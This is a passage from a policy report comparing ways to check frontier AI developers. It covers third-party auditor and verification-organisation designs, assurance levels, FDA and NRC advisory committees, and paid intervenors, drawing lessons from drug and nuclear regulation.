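To get a licence as an independent verification organisation (IVO), an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods and its staff's qualifications. The department would have to revoke the licence if the plan proved misleading, if the IVO lost its independence, or if its methods became obsolete. It would also have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

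The reporting rules are the best part of the design. The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. It would have seven days to report that new information had undermined an earlier finding, and 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary. The department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding. This would allow re-checks like those in Gujarat, although the bill doesn't require a minimum number.

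The developer would choose a licensed IVO. The section doesn't specify who would pay the IVO or who could dismiss it, so the developer would probably do both unless the department's conflict-of-interest rules prevented it. That would recreate the old Gujarat arrangement with a stricter licence. Congress could fix this with two short clauses requiring developers to pay for IVOs through a common fund and to get the department's consent before dropping one.

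The threat of revocation may also be weak. If only three organisations had licences, the department might hesitate to cancel one because that could leave a developer without a verifier. A credible threat would be especially important because the bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. This protection might attract more testers, since no small firm could pay the damages for a catastrophe, but it removes a reason for them to be careful.

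The House bill allows for a shortage of IVOs. Developers would have a year to comply after the department licensed the first IVO with room for a client, so the duty would never begin if no organisation qualified. Congress's audit office would report every year on how many IVOs there were and how independent they seemed.

### The White House accord, the European code and the states

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on voluntary commitments. President Trump published it on 29 September 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The commitments include internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering giving them legal force.

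The accord had no dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said after a meeting on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They would have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a meeting of independent board members by the same day to review compliance.

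Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published milestones also leave out how a company should choose its auditor, what access the auditor gets and who receives the report. With four weeks to hire someone, a company will probably turn to a firm it already knows. The accord may still be useful, because it will show how many competent auditors are available and what they charge.

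Under the European code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models should use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. A developer can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

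Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, but the developer judges first whether they apply. A company could define "qualified" so narrowly that nobody qualifies, or offer terms that no serious evaluator would accept. The code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days as one way to search for evaluators, which at least leaves a record that officials can check. Developers also have to explain to the AI Office why they used no outside evaluator. The code lets the developer choose the evaluator and doesn't set up a separate source of pay for evaluators.

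Illinois's audit requirement goes further than California's law, which requires developers only to describe how they use third parties, so they can comply by describing very little.

### An industry body or a federal research centre

AI companies could set up a self-regulatory body and run it under government supervision. American stockbrokers have such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Brokers fund it through fees, but the authority's own staff examine them, and no single broker can choose or dismiss its examiner. The authority can fine or expel brokers, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules.

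This would be harder to copy in an industry with so few leading companies. The brokers' body has thousands of members, so it can do without any one of them. If six AI companies paid equal shares, each would supply a sixth of the budget, and all six might prefer lenient rules. But rivals would have a reason to expose each other's shortcuts, and an accident at one company could bring strict laws on all of them. American nuclear operators created their own inspection body after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island for much the same reason, but the public regulator remained.

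The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research and development centres instead. These are private non-profit or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE. The Defense Department would designate some of them to assess models under Executive Order 14409, and federal agencies would still make the final decisions.

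The centres don't depend on money from developers because their contracts restrict outside work. They also have secure buildings, technical staff and working relationships with the agencies that run the current review. According to the proposal, an extra assessor would take time and money, but these existing resources make both manageable.

The proposal partly responds to the power of the NSA's director, who both sets and applies the classified standard. Outside assessors could catch mistakes in the standard, but they would depend on the government much as private testers depend on developers. A centre that gets most of its income from the Defense Department may hesitate to say that a defence agency's test is badly designed, or that a model the military wants is unsafe. Publishing an unclassified summary of each assessment would help, as would letting a second centre with a different sponsor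 repeat part of the work.

It is also unclear whether the centres have the right people. They have worked on AI and cybersecurity, but few outsiders have tested the largest models in depth. The Federation had earlier proposed a new centre for the Commerce Department in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, partly because such a centre can compete with industry for staff more easily than a government office can.

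### How much confidence an audit can give

All these designs could produce a document called an audit, but one tester might spend three weeks sending prompts while another might spend two years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The higher levels require more access and rely less on the company's own claims.

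| Level | Access | Time and rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; written reasoning; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; the full safety case; staff interviews | Several months; $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs |
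| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; the right to examine anything | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that also defeats the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced visits by several separate teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

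At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that the model could reliably help with a new kind of cyberattack. This is useful, but the auditor would largely be trusting the company's descriptions of its own work. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks whether staff followed the release procedure. This should expose carelessness and the selection of favourable results, so an authority needs at least AAL-2 if it is worried that a company tried eight test set-ups and disclosed only the one with the best result.

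The levels also differ in how much of the company the auditor can examine, from one system at AAL-1 to everything the company does at AAL-3. An auditor who examines only the public model can assess it correctly and still misjudge the company, because the developer may be using a more capable model internally or supplying a customer with a version that has weaker filters.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain. Many contributors work for organisations that test models or promote auditing, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the market growing. The framework is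 still useful because it states what each kind of audit can't detect.

Independence rules become stricter at each level too. At AAL-1, the auditor only has to disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, the auditor needs several sources of income, and staff must wait before moving between auditing and industry. At AAL-3, the money has to come from someone other than the audited company. The FRONTIER Act's access clause for IVOs might be broad enough for AAL-3, since it covers all the records, staff and systems that an assessor reasonably needs. But an IVO paid by the developer would not meet the AAL-3 independence rule.

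### The case against compulsory testing

The fees for compulsory testing would be small compared with what the companies concerned spend on AI. The annual audit in the FRONTIER Act would apply to developers that spend an average of at least $333 million a year on AI, so a $1 million audit would add at most 0.3%. At the threshold for an IVO, average spending is about $3.3 billion a year, and a $5 million assessment would add 0.15%. Staff time and delay could cost more than the fees. The bill limits the delay by allowing release before an audit is finished, but this also means that a developer could release a model before anyone had assessed it.

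Leaks are a more serious worry. A tester who works for several developers learns secrets from all of them, and one careless employee could expose a way around a model's safeguards. Companies already manage similar risks during mergers, when separate "clean teams" read a rival's confidential files and stay out of business decisions. Technical protection is less mature. Brundage and colleagues mention a secure evaluation system that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried, but only on small models not in commercial use.

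Security rules can also hinder independent testers. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer restrict note-taking and copying during the annual audit, and an auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to defend an unwelcome finding. For IVOs, the bill requires security rules to be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the IVO must report any significant limit on its access. The annual audit should have the same protections. Brundage and colleagues would go further by having auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

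The best-supported objection is that testing will become box-ticking. Gujarat required audits for more than a decade and mostly got cheap paperwork, which the Board hardly read because it did not trust the figures. AI audits could go the same way, especially if they only check whether a developer followed a framework that it wrote itself. A company that promises to keep risk "acceptable" without defining the word will pass easily. But better rules in Gujarat made the same auditors much more honest. The lesson for AI is to settle how testers are chosen and paid, and how their work is re-checked, before making audits compulsory, and to let testers judge the framework as well as compliance with it.

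The shortage of experts is the hardest problem to solve. If a law suddenly requires dozens of audits, unqualified firms will enter the market, and their approval could be worse than no audit because people would rely on it. Strict independence rules leave even fewer eligible testers, since many of the best have worked for a developer or hope to. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists for each subject, and that a body like the one that oversees the auditors of American companies could accredit AI auditors and check their work.

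A law could also start by covering only the six companies that signed the accord and requiring a full assessment once a year. Six teams would be enough for that, plus one more to repeat a fifth of the tests. The authority could extend the duty to other developers as more testers qualified. Relaxing the independence rules to get more testers would be a mistake, because Gujarat had plenty of auditors under weak rules and its regulator learned very little from them.

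### How the designs compare

A design scores one point for each of the four powers that the company under test does not hold, half a point where the company shares the power or faces a significant limit on it, and nothing where the company holds it alone. Where the rules do not assign a power, the table shows the likely default in brackets. The scores measure only independence from the company, so the research centres get full marks even though they depend on the government and have limited experience with the largest models. The annual audit in the FRONTIER Act scores no better than the old Gujarat system, although it would make the auditors' methods public.

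| Design | Who selects the tester? | Who pays? | Who sees the report first? | Who can dismiss the tester? | Score out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Plant | Plant and regulator together | Plant | ½ |
| Gujarat, new system | Random draw | Central pool | Plant and regulator together | Not the plant | 3½ |
| White House accord | Developer | (Developer) | (Developer) | (Developer) | 0 |
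| EU code of practice | Developer | (Developer) | (Developer) | (Developer) | 0 |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Developer | Developer, but not according to the result | Developer | (Developer) | ½ |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Developer, from a licensed list | (Developer) | Developer and government together | (Developer) | 1 |
| Self-regulatory body | Industry body | Member companies jointly | Industry body | Industry body | 2 |
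| Federal research centres | Defense Department | Federal government | (Federal agencies) | (Federal government) | 4 |

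## Using advisory committees to question the evidence

An advisory committee is a group of outside experts who question the evidence an authority already has, rather than producing new evidence about a model as independent testers do. They read the file, hear from the applicant and the authority's staff, and give a formal opinion. The authority can reject that opinion, but this is harder to do quietly if the experts gave their reasons in public.

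### How an FDA committee reaches a vote

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) describes how the agency chooses their members and checks them for conflicts of interest. A meeting on a new drug usually goes like this:

1. FDA staff decide that they want advice and what expertise they need. The agency appoints standing members for up to four years and can add temporary members for a single meeting. The two committees that review opioid painkillers each have 11 core voting seats, including one for a consumer representative.
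2. Members disclose their investments, grants and consulting work. The agency excludes anyone with a financial conflict or grants a waiver, which it must publish.
3. Members read briefing documents by the company and the FDA's reviewers. The public gets these at least two business days before the meeting.
4. The company and the reviewers present their analyses and take questions. Members of the public then have at least an hour to speak.
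5. Members discuss questions that the FDA has written. They vote simultaneously, so that nobody follows the first speaker, and then explain their votes.
6. The FDA decides. The responsible official has 90 days to tell the affected parties the decision or the reason for the delay, and must record the reasons for the final decision.

The FDA controls most of this process, including whether it happens. By law, it must either refer a new drug to a committee or give written reasons for not doing so, according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021, according to *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022).

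### How often the FDA follows the vote

Joseph Daval and colleagues examined 409 drug committee meetings from 2010 to 2021 in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023). They found that 88% of the FDA's actions matched the committee's vote. The FDA granted approval after 97% of favourable votes but refused it after only 67% of unfavourable ones. According to AJMC (2024), Daval said that about one approval a year went against a committee's advice.

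Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found the opposite pattern in 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015. The FDA disagreed with about 22% of recommendations, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. Part of the difference may come from when the researchers recorded the FDA's decision. In 48 of the 62 stricter decisions the FDA turned down a new product, but it later approved 29 of those products, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. A study that looked only at the first decision would count those 29 approvals as refusals. Zhang and colleagues also included medical devices.

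Neither study can show how much the committees influenced officials. Officials and committee members read the same file, so they would often agree even if the officials ignored the vote.

### Members' financial ties

The health economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied the votes of nearly 1,400 FDA committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members with no financial ties voted for the applying company's product 52% of the time, compared with 63% for members with ties only to that company and 84% for those who sat on its advisory board and no other company's. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias.

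A company may recruit advisers who already like its drug, so the money didn't necessarily change anyone's vote. An earlier study of 221 meetings, by Peter Lurie and colleagues in 2006, found that removing every member with a conflict of interest would not have reversed any result. Financial ties therefore seem to matter most when a vote is close.

The FDA now excludes few members and grants few waivers. Across 17 meetings on opioids and other painkillers, it sent 496 invitations, and members sat out 15 times. It granted one waiver, to a member who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. But GAO found that the agency had withdrawn its guidance on judging financial conflicts in 2019 and hadn't replaced it, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats members consistently. The rules are looser for people who speak in the public session, because the agency encourages them to disclose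 payments from the company but can't require it.

### The aducanumab vote

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because an interim analysis predicted that both would fail. The company later analysed a larger set of data and found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial still showed no benefit.

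The FDA took the application to a committee in November 2020. The briefing document was unusual because the agency and Biogen had written much of it together, while an FDA statistician who disagreed put his case in a separate review. The FDA asked the committee whether the successful trial, viewed without regard to the failed one, was strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. The final question was whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain.

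The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, on different grounds. Aducanumab clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of Alzheimer's patients, and the agency decided that this was reasonably likely to help them. Officials had told the committee the previous November that they were not using amyloid to predict benefit, so the members never voted on the argument the FDA used to approve the drug. Three members resigned, and one of them, Aaron Kesselheim, said it might be the worst approval decision he could remember, according to *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*.

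The drug was approved despite the vote, but the experts' objections were already on the public record. Congress investigated the approval, and in 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage largely to patients in clinical trials. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. Medicare did its own review of the evidence, so the committee was not solely responsible for what followed, but the same objections would have been much easier to ignore if the experts had made them in a private meeting.

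An AI authority could sidestep its committee in the same way. It might ask whether a model is safe for general release, be told it is not, and then approve the model for "trusted partners" under safeguards the members never discussed. The law should require officials to consult the committee again if they change the grounds for approval.

### The nuclear committee that Congress requires

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has less choice about seeking advice, because the Atomic Energy Act establishes an Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) and requires it to review every application to build or operate a commercial power reactor. The committee's written report becomes part of the record. The Commission appoints up to 15 members, usually for four years.

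The committee's members are part-time experts, but they have more time than an FDA panel that meets for a day. The Federal Register's *Request for Qualified Candidates for Appointment to the Advisory Committee* (2026) asks for about 100 days a year. Members need a security clearance and may have to sell shares or give up contracts.

The committee's work on the NuScale reactor shows that experts can find safety problems in an applicant's own file. The reactor's cooling water contains boron, which restrains the chain reaction, but boron stays behind when water boils. In March 2020 members warned that, in an accident, condensed steam with too little boron could flow back to the fuel and restart the reaction, Adrian Cho reported in *Science* that August. NuScale changed the design to mix more boron into the returning water. In July the committee supported certification, but warned that operators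 could still push boron-poor water into the core while recovering from an accident.

### Cuts to both committees in 2025 and 2026

The FDA's leaders turned against advisory committee meetings on individual drugs in 2025. George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from them, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He thought they were redundant and took a lot of work. STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* reported another official's complaint that members "do not do their homework".

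BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the FDA held seven advisory committee meetings in 2025, compared with an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024. The agency also went against the committees' votes more often than in 2020 to 2024, when it did so 16% of the time, although with so few meetings one or two cases could account for the difference. BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* reports that the agency then held no drug committee meetings for nine months, until a committee considered two cancer drug applications from AstraZeneca on 30 April 2026.

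The FDA also began using "expert panels", which its officials say fall outside the law on advisory committees. According to RAPS, Daval and Kesselheim argue that the panels may be unlawful and let the agency avoid independent advice it can't predict.

More meetings don't guarantee better advice. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a committee narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective. The result suited the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Before the meeting, FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. In September the agency announced a nationwide search for new members (FDA, 2026).

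In May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to cut the nuclear committee's functions to the legal minimum, as the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* explains. The agency published a rule to do this on 17 November 2026, and it takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the rule ends the committee's automatic review of licence renewals, 85 of which are still to come, and stops it from starting its own studies without the Commission's approval.

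Gayed, who writes for investors and welcomes the change, argues that the committee was rechecking work the NRC's staff had already finished and adding months to reviews. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also supports the rule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). But the NRC estimates that the change will save only 87.5 hours of review per renewal, or about 11 working days for one person. A second review of a plant that may run for another 20 years seems worth that time.

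The duties that Congress wrote into law have survived, while the president and the NRC could remove most of the others. An AI law should therefore list the applications that must go to a committee.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU AI Act creates a scientific panel that can act without waiting for an application. The Commission selects the experts, who must be independent of AI providers and publish their interests. Rules from March 2025 allow up to 60 members with renewable two-year terms, and the Commission invited experts to apply that June.

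Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter duties. The alert must give facts and reasons. The Commission can then demand documents or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to. Article 90 also doesn't require the Commission to publish an alert or explain why it took no action, so outsiders have little way to judge how active the panel is.

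| | FDA drug committee | ACRS | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the review? | FDA | Congress, by law, for new reactors | The panel can start by issuing an alert |
| What does it produce? | A public vote with reasons | A written report | An alert or advice to the AI Office |
| Can it get evidence from outside the file? | Only by asking the FDA or the company | By asking NRC staff or the applicant, or using consultants | By asking the Commission to demand it from the developer |
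| Must the authority follow it? | No | No | No |

### Designing a committee for AI

A standing committee suits AI better than one called case by case. Its members have time to learn how developers test their models, and officials can't avoid consulting it when they expect an unwelcome answer. The workload is manageable. If six developers each release four models a year, the committee has 24 to review. Fifteen members working in three groups of five would review eight models per group. If each member worked 100 days a year, they would have about 12 days per model. The committee could add temporary experts for subjects such as virology.

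Conflicts of interest will be harder to avoid than in medicine, since many of the best experts have worked for a developer and may own its shares. Anyone with a stake in the applicant or a direct rival should be able to present evidence and answer questions, but not vote. A disclosure form won't reveal that a member hopes to work for a developer next year. Banning members from taking money from a developer for a year after voting would help, though it would deter some good people.

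Members will also need security clearance to read some of the most important results, because the NSA's benchmarks for hacking are classified. Clearance can take months, and requiring it would probably exclude most foreign experts. The authority could clear the standing members, let them discuss classified results in private, and require them to publish their vote and as much of their reasoning as possible. Temporary members without clearance could still work on the rest of the file.

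An AI committee should be able to order new tests as well as review existing ones. When an FDA committee wants another trial, the results may take years. In the earlier example, an AI test run used about three chip-minutes, so 8,000 new attempts with a better prompt would take 400 chip-hours, or four hours on 100 chips. A member could request the test in the morning and see the result before the vote. A fixed allowance of computing time for each application would prevent members from delaying a release indefinitely by requesting more tests.

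### When the committee sees only the applicant's data

The main weakness of an advisory committee is that its members usually can't tell whether an applicant's data are complete, although they can challenge how the applicant interprets them. In September 2006 an FDA committee met to discuss the safety of Trasylol, a Bayer drug that reduces bleeding during heart surgery. It concluded that the benefits still justified using the drug in some bypass patients. Bayer already had preliminary results from a study of about 67,000 patients' records, which suggested a higher risk of death and kidney damage, but it had told neither the committee nor the FDA. The agency found out days later, when one of the researchers contacted it.

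Bayer suspended sales of the drug in 2007 after another trial found more deaths, and European regulators later questioned that trial and allowed limited use. But the experts who voted in 2006, though capable, had no chance to weigh evidence that already existed.

More members wouldn't have helped. In the earlier example of a developer that ran eight tests and submitted only the best result, a reader of the file would put the chance that the model was safe at 82%, when it should be 55%. Eleven experts reading the same file would all make the same mistake, and a unanimous vote would only make the authority more confident in the wrong estimate.

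The NuScale case went better because the behaviour of boron in boiling water is public knowledge, so committee members could notice that the analysis left something out. AI has few laws of that kind, so an expert who sees that a model failed a hacking test can't work out from first principles that it passed the same test with a different prompt.

The committee should get the index of all test runs, any written objections by the developer's staff, and the reports of independent testers. At every meeting, members should ask the developer, on the record, whether it knows of any relevant result that isn't in the file. Someone who knows of one then has to disclose it or lie to the authority, and lying is much riskier than leaving a result out of the file. The developer should have to send the people who ran the tests, because an executive who has never heard of the missing result can honestly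 answer no.

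## Funding outside parties to challenge the applicant

An intervenor is an outside party, such as a group of scientists, a town or a campaign organisation, with a formal right to contest an application. Unlike a member of an expert committee, an intervenor usually wants to find something wrong with the evidence.

To test a technical claim, an intervenor must be able to obtain the applicant's and the authority's documents, call witnesses and question those of other parties, submit its own analysis, and appeal against the decision. Someone who can only speak at a public meeting has none of these powers, and officials can proceed without addressing what they said.

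### The core cooling hearings of 1972 and 1973

In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at a government site in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated the model electrically, let its cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept about 90% of the emergency water from reaching the core, and that water flowed out through the break. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, but the result cast doubt on the calculations behind every reactor licence.

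According to the NRC's history of the period, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed reactors before the NRC existed, tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim criteria for cooling systems. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded two years earlier to protest against the misuse of technology, called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless". A hearing transcript from the NRC shows that in November, opponents of the Indian Point plant in New York brought in Daniel Ford, one of the group's authors, to help question witnesses. To avoid arguing over the criteria at every plant, the AEC opened a single national hearing on them in January 1972.

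The parties were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a consortium of 18 utilities, and the Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of 60 citizens' groups. The Union of Concerned Scientists did the coalition's technical work, according to *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1974) by Ford and the MIT physicist Henry Kendall.

The parties could question each other's witnesses and demand the documents those witnesses relied on, and the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promised to base its rule on the hearing record. The AEC's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) reports that the intervenors had more than 50 of the first 122 hearing days for their questions. The staff released well over 50,000 pages, including internal memoranda they could lawfully have withheld, early drafts, and secretaries' notes of discussions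 with consultants.

These documents and witnesses showed that the government's experts disagreed with each other. The staff presented five witnesses from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and seven from Aerojet Nuclear, the contractor that ran the Idaho tests, and some of them initially disagreed with the staff's technical views. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, two AEC reviewers who largely opposed the staff's original position, also put their views on the record. The AEC refused to make the 15 members of its reactor safeguards committee testify, but they answered the intervenors' written questions. *Assessment of emergency core cooling system effectiveness*, a review of the testimony, reports that the members named 15 technical factors that nobody had proved to be conservative (certain to err on the safe side). The committee still thought that the plants could operate without undue risk.

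### What the hearings changed

The AEC adopted a stricter rule in December 1973. After experiments on when the fuel's metal casing becomes brittle, the rule lowered the limit on the casing's calculated temperature from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. It also limited oxidation of the casing to 17% of its thickness. Companies had to calculate how the casing would swell and burst, which affects the flow of cooling water, and to model the flow through the hottest part of the core more realistically.

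The intervenors were not solely responsible for the new rule. The AEC's staff wrote that the combination of a temperature limit and an oxidation limit had already been foreseen in the interim policy. The staff were defending their own conduct, but the experiments would probably have led to some change even without a hearing. The intervenors did clearly make the agency's internal doubts public and make its staff give reasons for each part of the new rule.

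Much stayed the same. The AEC excluded the causes and likelihood of a loss of coolant from the hearing because the rule assumed the accident had happened. The intervenors called some of the decisions about the hearing's scope "prejudicial misconduct". Existing plants kept running while their owners redid the calculations. In 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down 20 plants or reduce their power, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. NRC* (1975).

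The new rule did not settle the science either. In 1975 a technical review quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter (FAS 1975) found that no computer program could adequately describe the detailed flow of water in a reactor during an accident, and that many reactor engineers thought the new requirements too conservative.

The intervenors did their work without public funding. The hearings are therefore good evidence that technically competent challengers can improve a safety review, but they provide little evidence about whether an authority can produce such challengers by paying them.

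### Why American nuclear intervenors get nothing

In November 1974 the AEC tentatively concluded that it had the power to pay intervenors who could not afford to take part. Environmental Law Reporter's *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings* records that the NRC then commissioned a law firm to study the idea and received more than 60 comments on the study. In 1976 the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, confirmed that the NRC could pay intervenors who could not afford to participate and whose participation was necessary for opposing views to get a proper hearing. The NRC adopted a stricter version of this test, also contained in the opinion, and decided to pay nobody, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *NRC Declines to Fund Indigent Participants in Agency Proceedings*.

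Congress then barred the NRC, in the appropriations act for 1981, from using its funds to pay the expenses of intervenors or "otherwise compensate" them. GAO's *Propriety of Procedural Cost Reduction Program for Intervenors Instituted by NRC* explains that the ban was so broad that the NRC could not even give every party free transcripts of its hearings. According to GAO's *Whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission May Pay Attorneys' Fees and Costs* (1988), the NRC could still pay legal costs that a court awarded to someone who had successfully challenged one of its rules, because that person was not an intervenor. In 1992 Congress extended the ban to later appropriations acts.

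### California and Canada

California lets intervenors claim payment in cases about electricity, gas and other utilities. A group has to show that taking part would cause it significant financial hardship and that it made a "substantial contribution" to the decision, for instance because the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) adopted one of its factual arguments. The utility pays the award and recovers the money from its customers.

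Groups have to do the work first and then wait to be paid. The Utility Reform Network and the Natural Resources Defense Council claimed $509,228 in June 2024, and CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2025) shows the claim still with staff in December 2025, more than 17 months later. The Green Power Institute claimed $403,164 in December 2024 and was still waiting in August 2026, over 19 months later, according to CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026). Only an organisation with savings or other income can cover that much money for so long.

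Canada's nuclear regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), approves grants before a hearing. Grant applicants must offer "new, distinctive and valuable information" on a specific topic. A panel of outside experts recommends who should get money and how much. For a November 2026 hearing on a uranium plant in Port Hope, Ontario, the CNSC offered up to C$150,000 and approved C$90,781, according to the CNSC's *Participant funding for Cameco's application to renew its licence*. Five First Nations and a local health committee shared the C$90,781.

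Other Canadian grants vary widely. The CNSC approved C$150,176 for one First Nation, Kebaowek, to take part in consultation on a nuclear waste site in 2026. CNSC's *Participant Funding Program decision* lists C$12,000 for a radiation safety institute and C$8,806 for an environmental law charity. The CNSC also approved up to C$494,467 for comments on its yearly reports on how licence holders performed in 2024, according to its *Participant funding for regulatory oversight reports for the 2024 calendar year* (2025). According to the grants directory helloDarwin, recipients know in advance what they can claim but receive the money only after delivering the work.

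| | NRC, United States | Utility cases, California | Nuclear hearings, Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Nobody | The utility, and through it the customers | The regulator, which charges most of its costs to licence holders |
| When do they know the amount? | – | After the decision | Before the hearing |
| What earns the money? | – | A substantial contribution to the decision | New, distinctive and valuable information |
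| Example | None | US$403,164 claimed by one group | C$90,781 shared by six groups |

California's test bases payment on whether a group influenced the decision, so a group that investigates a serious concern and finds nothing wrong may receive nothing. Canada's test considers the information a group provides, which is closer to what a safety authority needs. But C$15,000 will pay for someone to read the file carefully, not to redo the applicant's calculations.

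### Whether the money changes decisions

There is little evidence that this funding changes decisions. Every award in California includes a finding that the funded group contributed to the decision, but the commission might have reached the same decision without the group. The Environmental Defense Fund's *How Intervenor Compensation Strengthens Utility Decision-Making* draws on surveys, interviews and focus groups with people involved in such schemes. Their views are useful on how to run a scheme, but they can't show what would have happened without one. The organisation also benefits from this funding, and had a claim for $37,883 pending in California in December 2025.

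Kebaowek First Nation did change an outcome by going to court. In February 2025 a Canadian federal court ruled that the CNSC had not consulted the First Nation properly before approving the waste site, and ordered more consultation. The case was about Indigenous rights rather than safety calculations, but it shows why the right to appeal matters, because the regulator had already heard the objections and approved the site.

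### Delay, repeat players and hostility to the technology

Critics of this funding say it causes delay. The core cooling hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973, and the AEC's staff complained of page after page of hostile questions. The authority can reduce delay by limiting the time for questions and by paying a fixed sum, since an hourly fee gives a group a reason to prolong the case. The AEC's attempt to settle the matter quietly in 1971 didn't save time, because it gave critics a second grievance and led to the hearing the AEC had hoped to avoid.

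The same organisations also tend to collect most of the money. In 2025, a group called Consumer Watchdog received $1,427,281 from California's separate scheme for challenging insurance prices. Araullo reports in *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows* that this was 97% of the year's awards and more than double what the group received in 2024. An insurers' association told The Answer San Diego that the group had a monopoly on a "cash cow" (*'Rewarding delay:' CA insurance 'intervenor' collected big fees in '25*). Insurers have an interest in weaker opposition, but the state's insurance commissioner has also proposed reforms to spread the money more widely, according to Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says* (2026).

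Experience helps a challenger, since a newcomer would struggle to read a complicated file in time. Funding only one organisation is still risky, because the authority then hears only that organisation's concerns. Paying part of the grant in advance would let smaller groups compete, and the authority could limit how many grants one group receives in a year.

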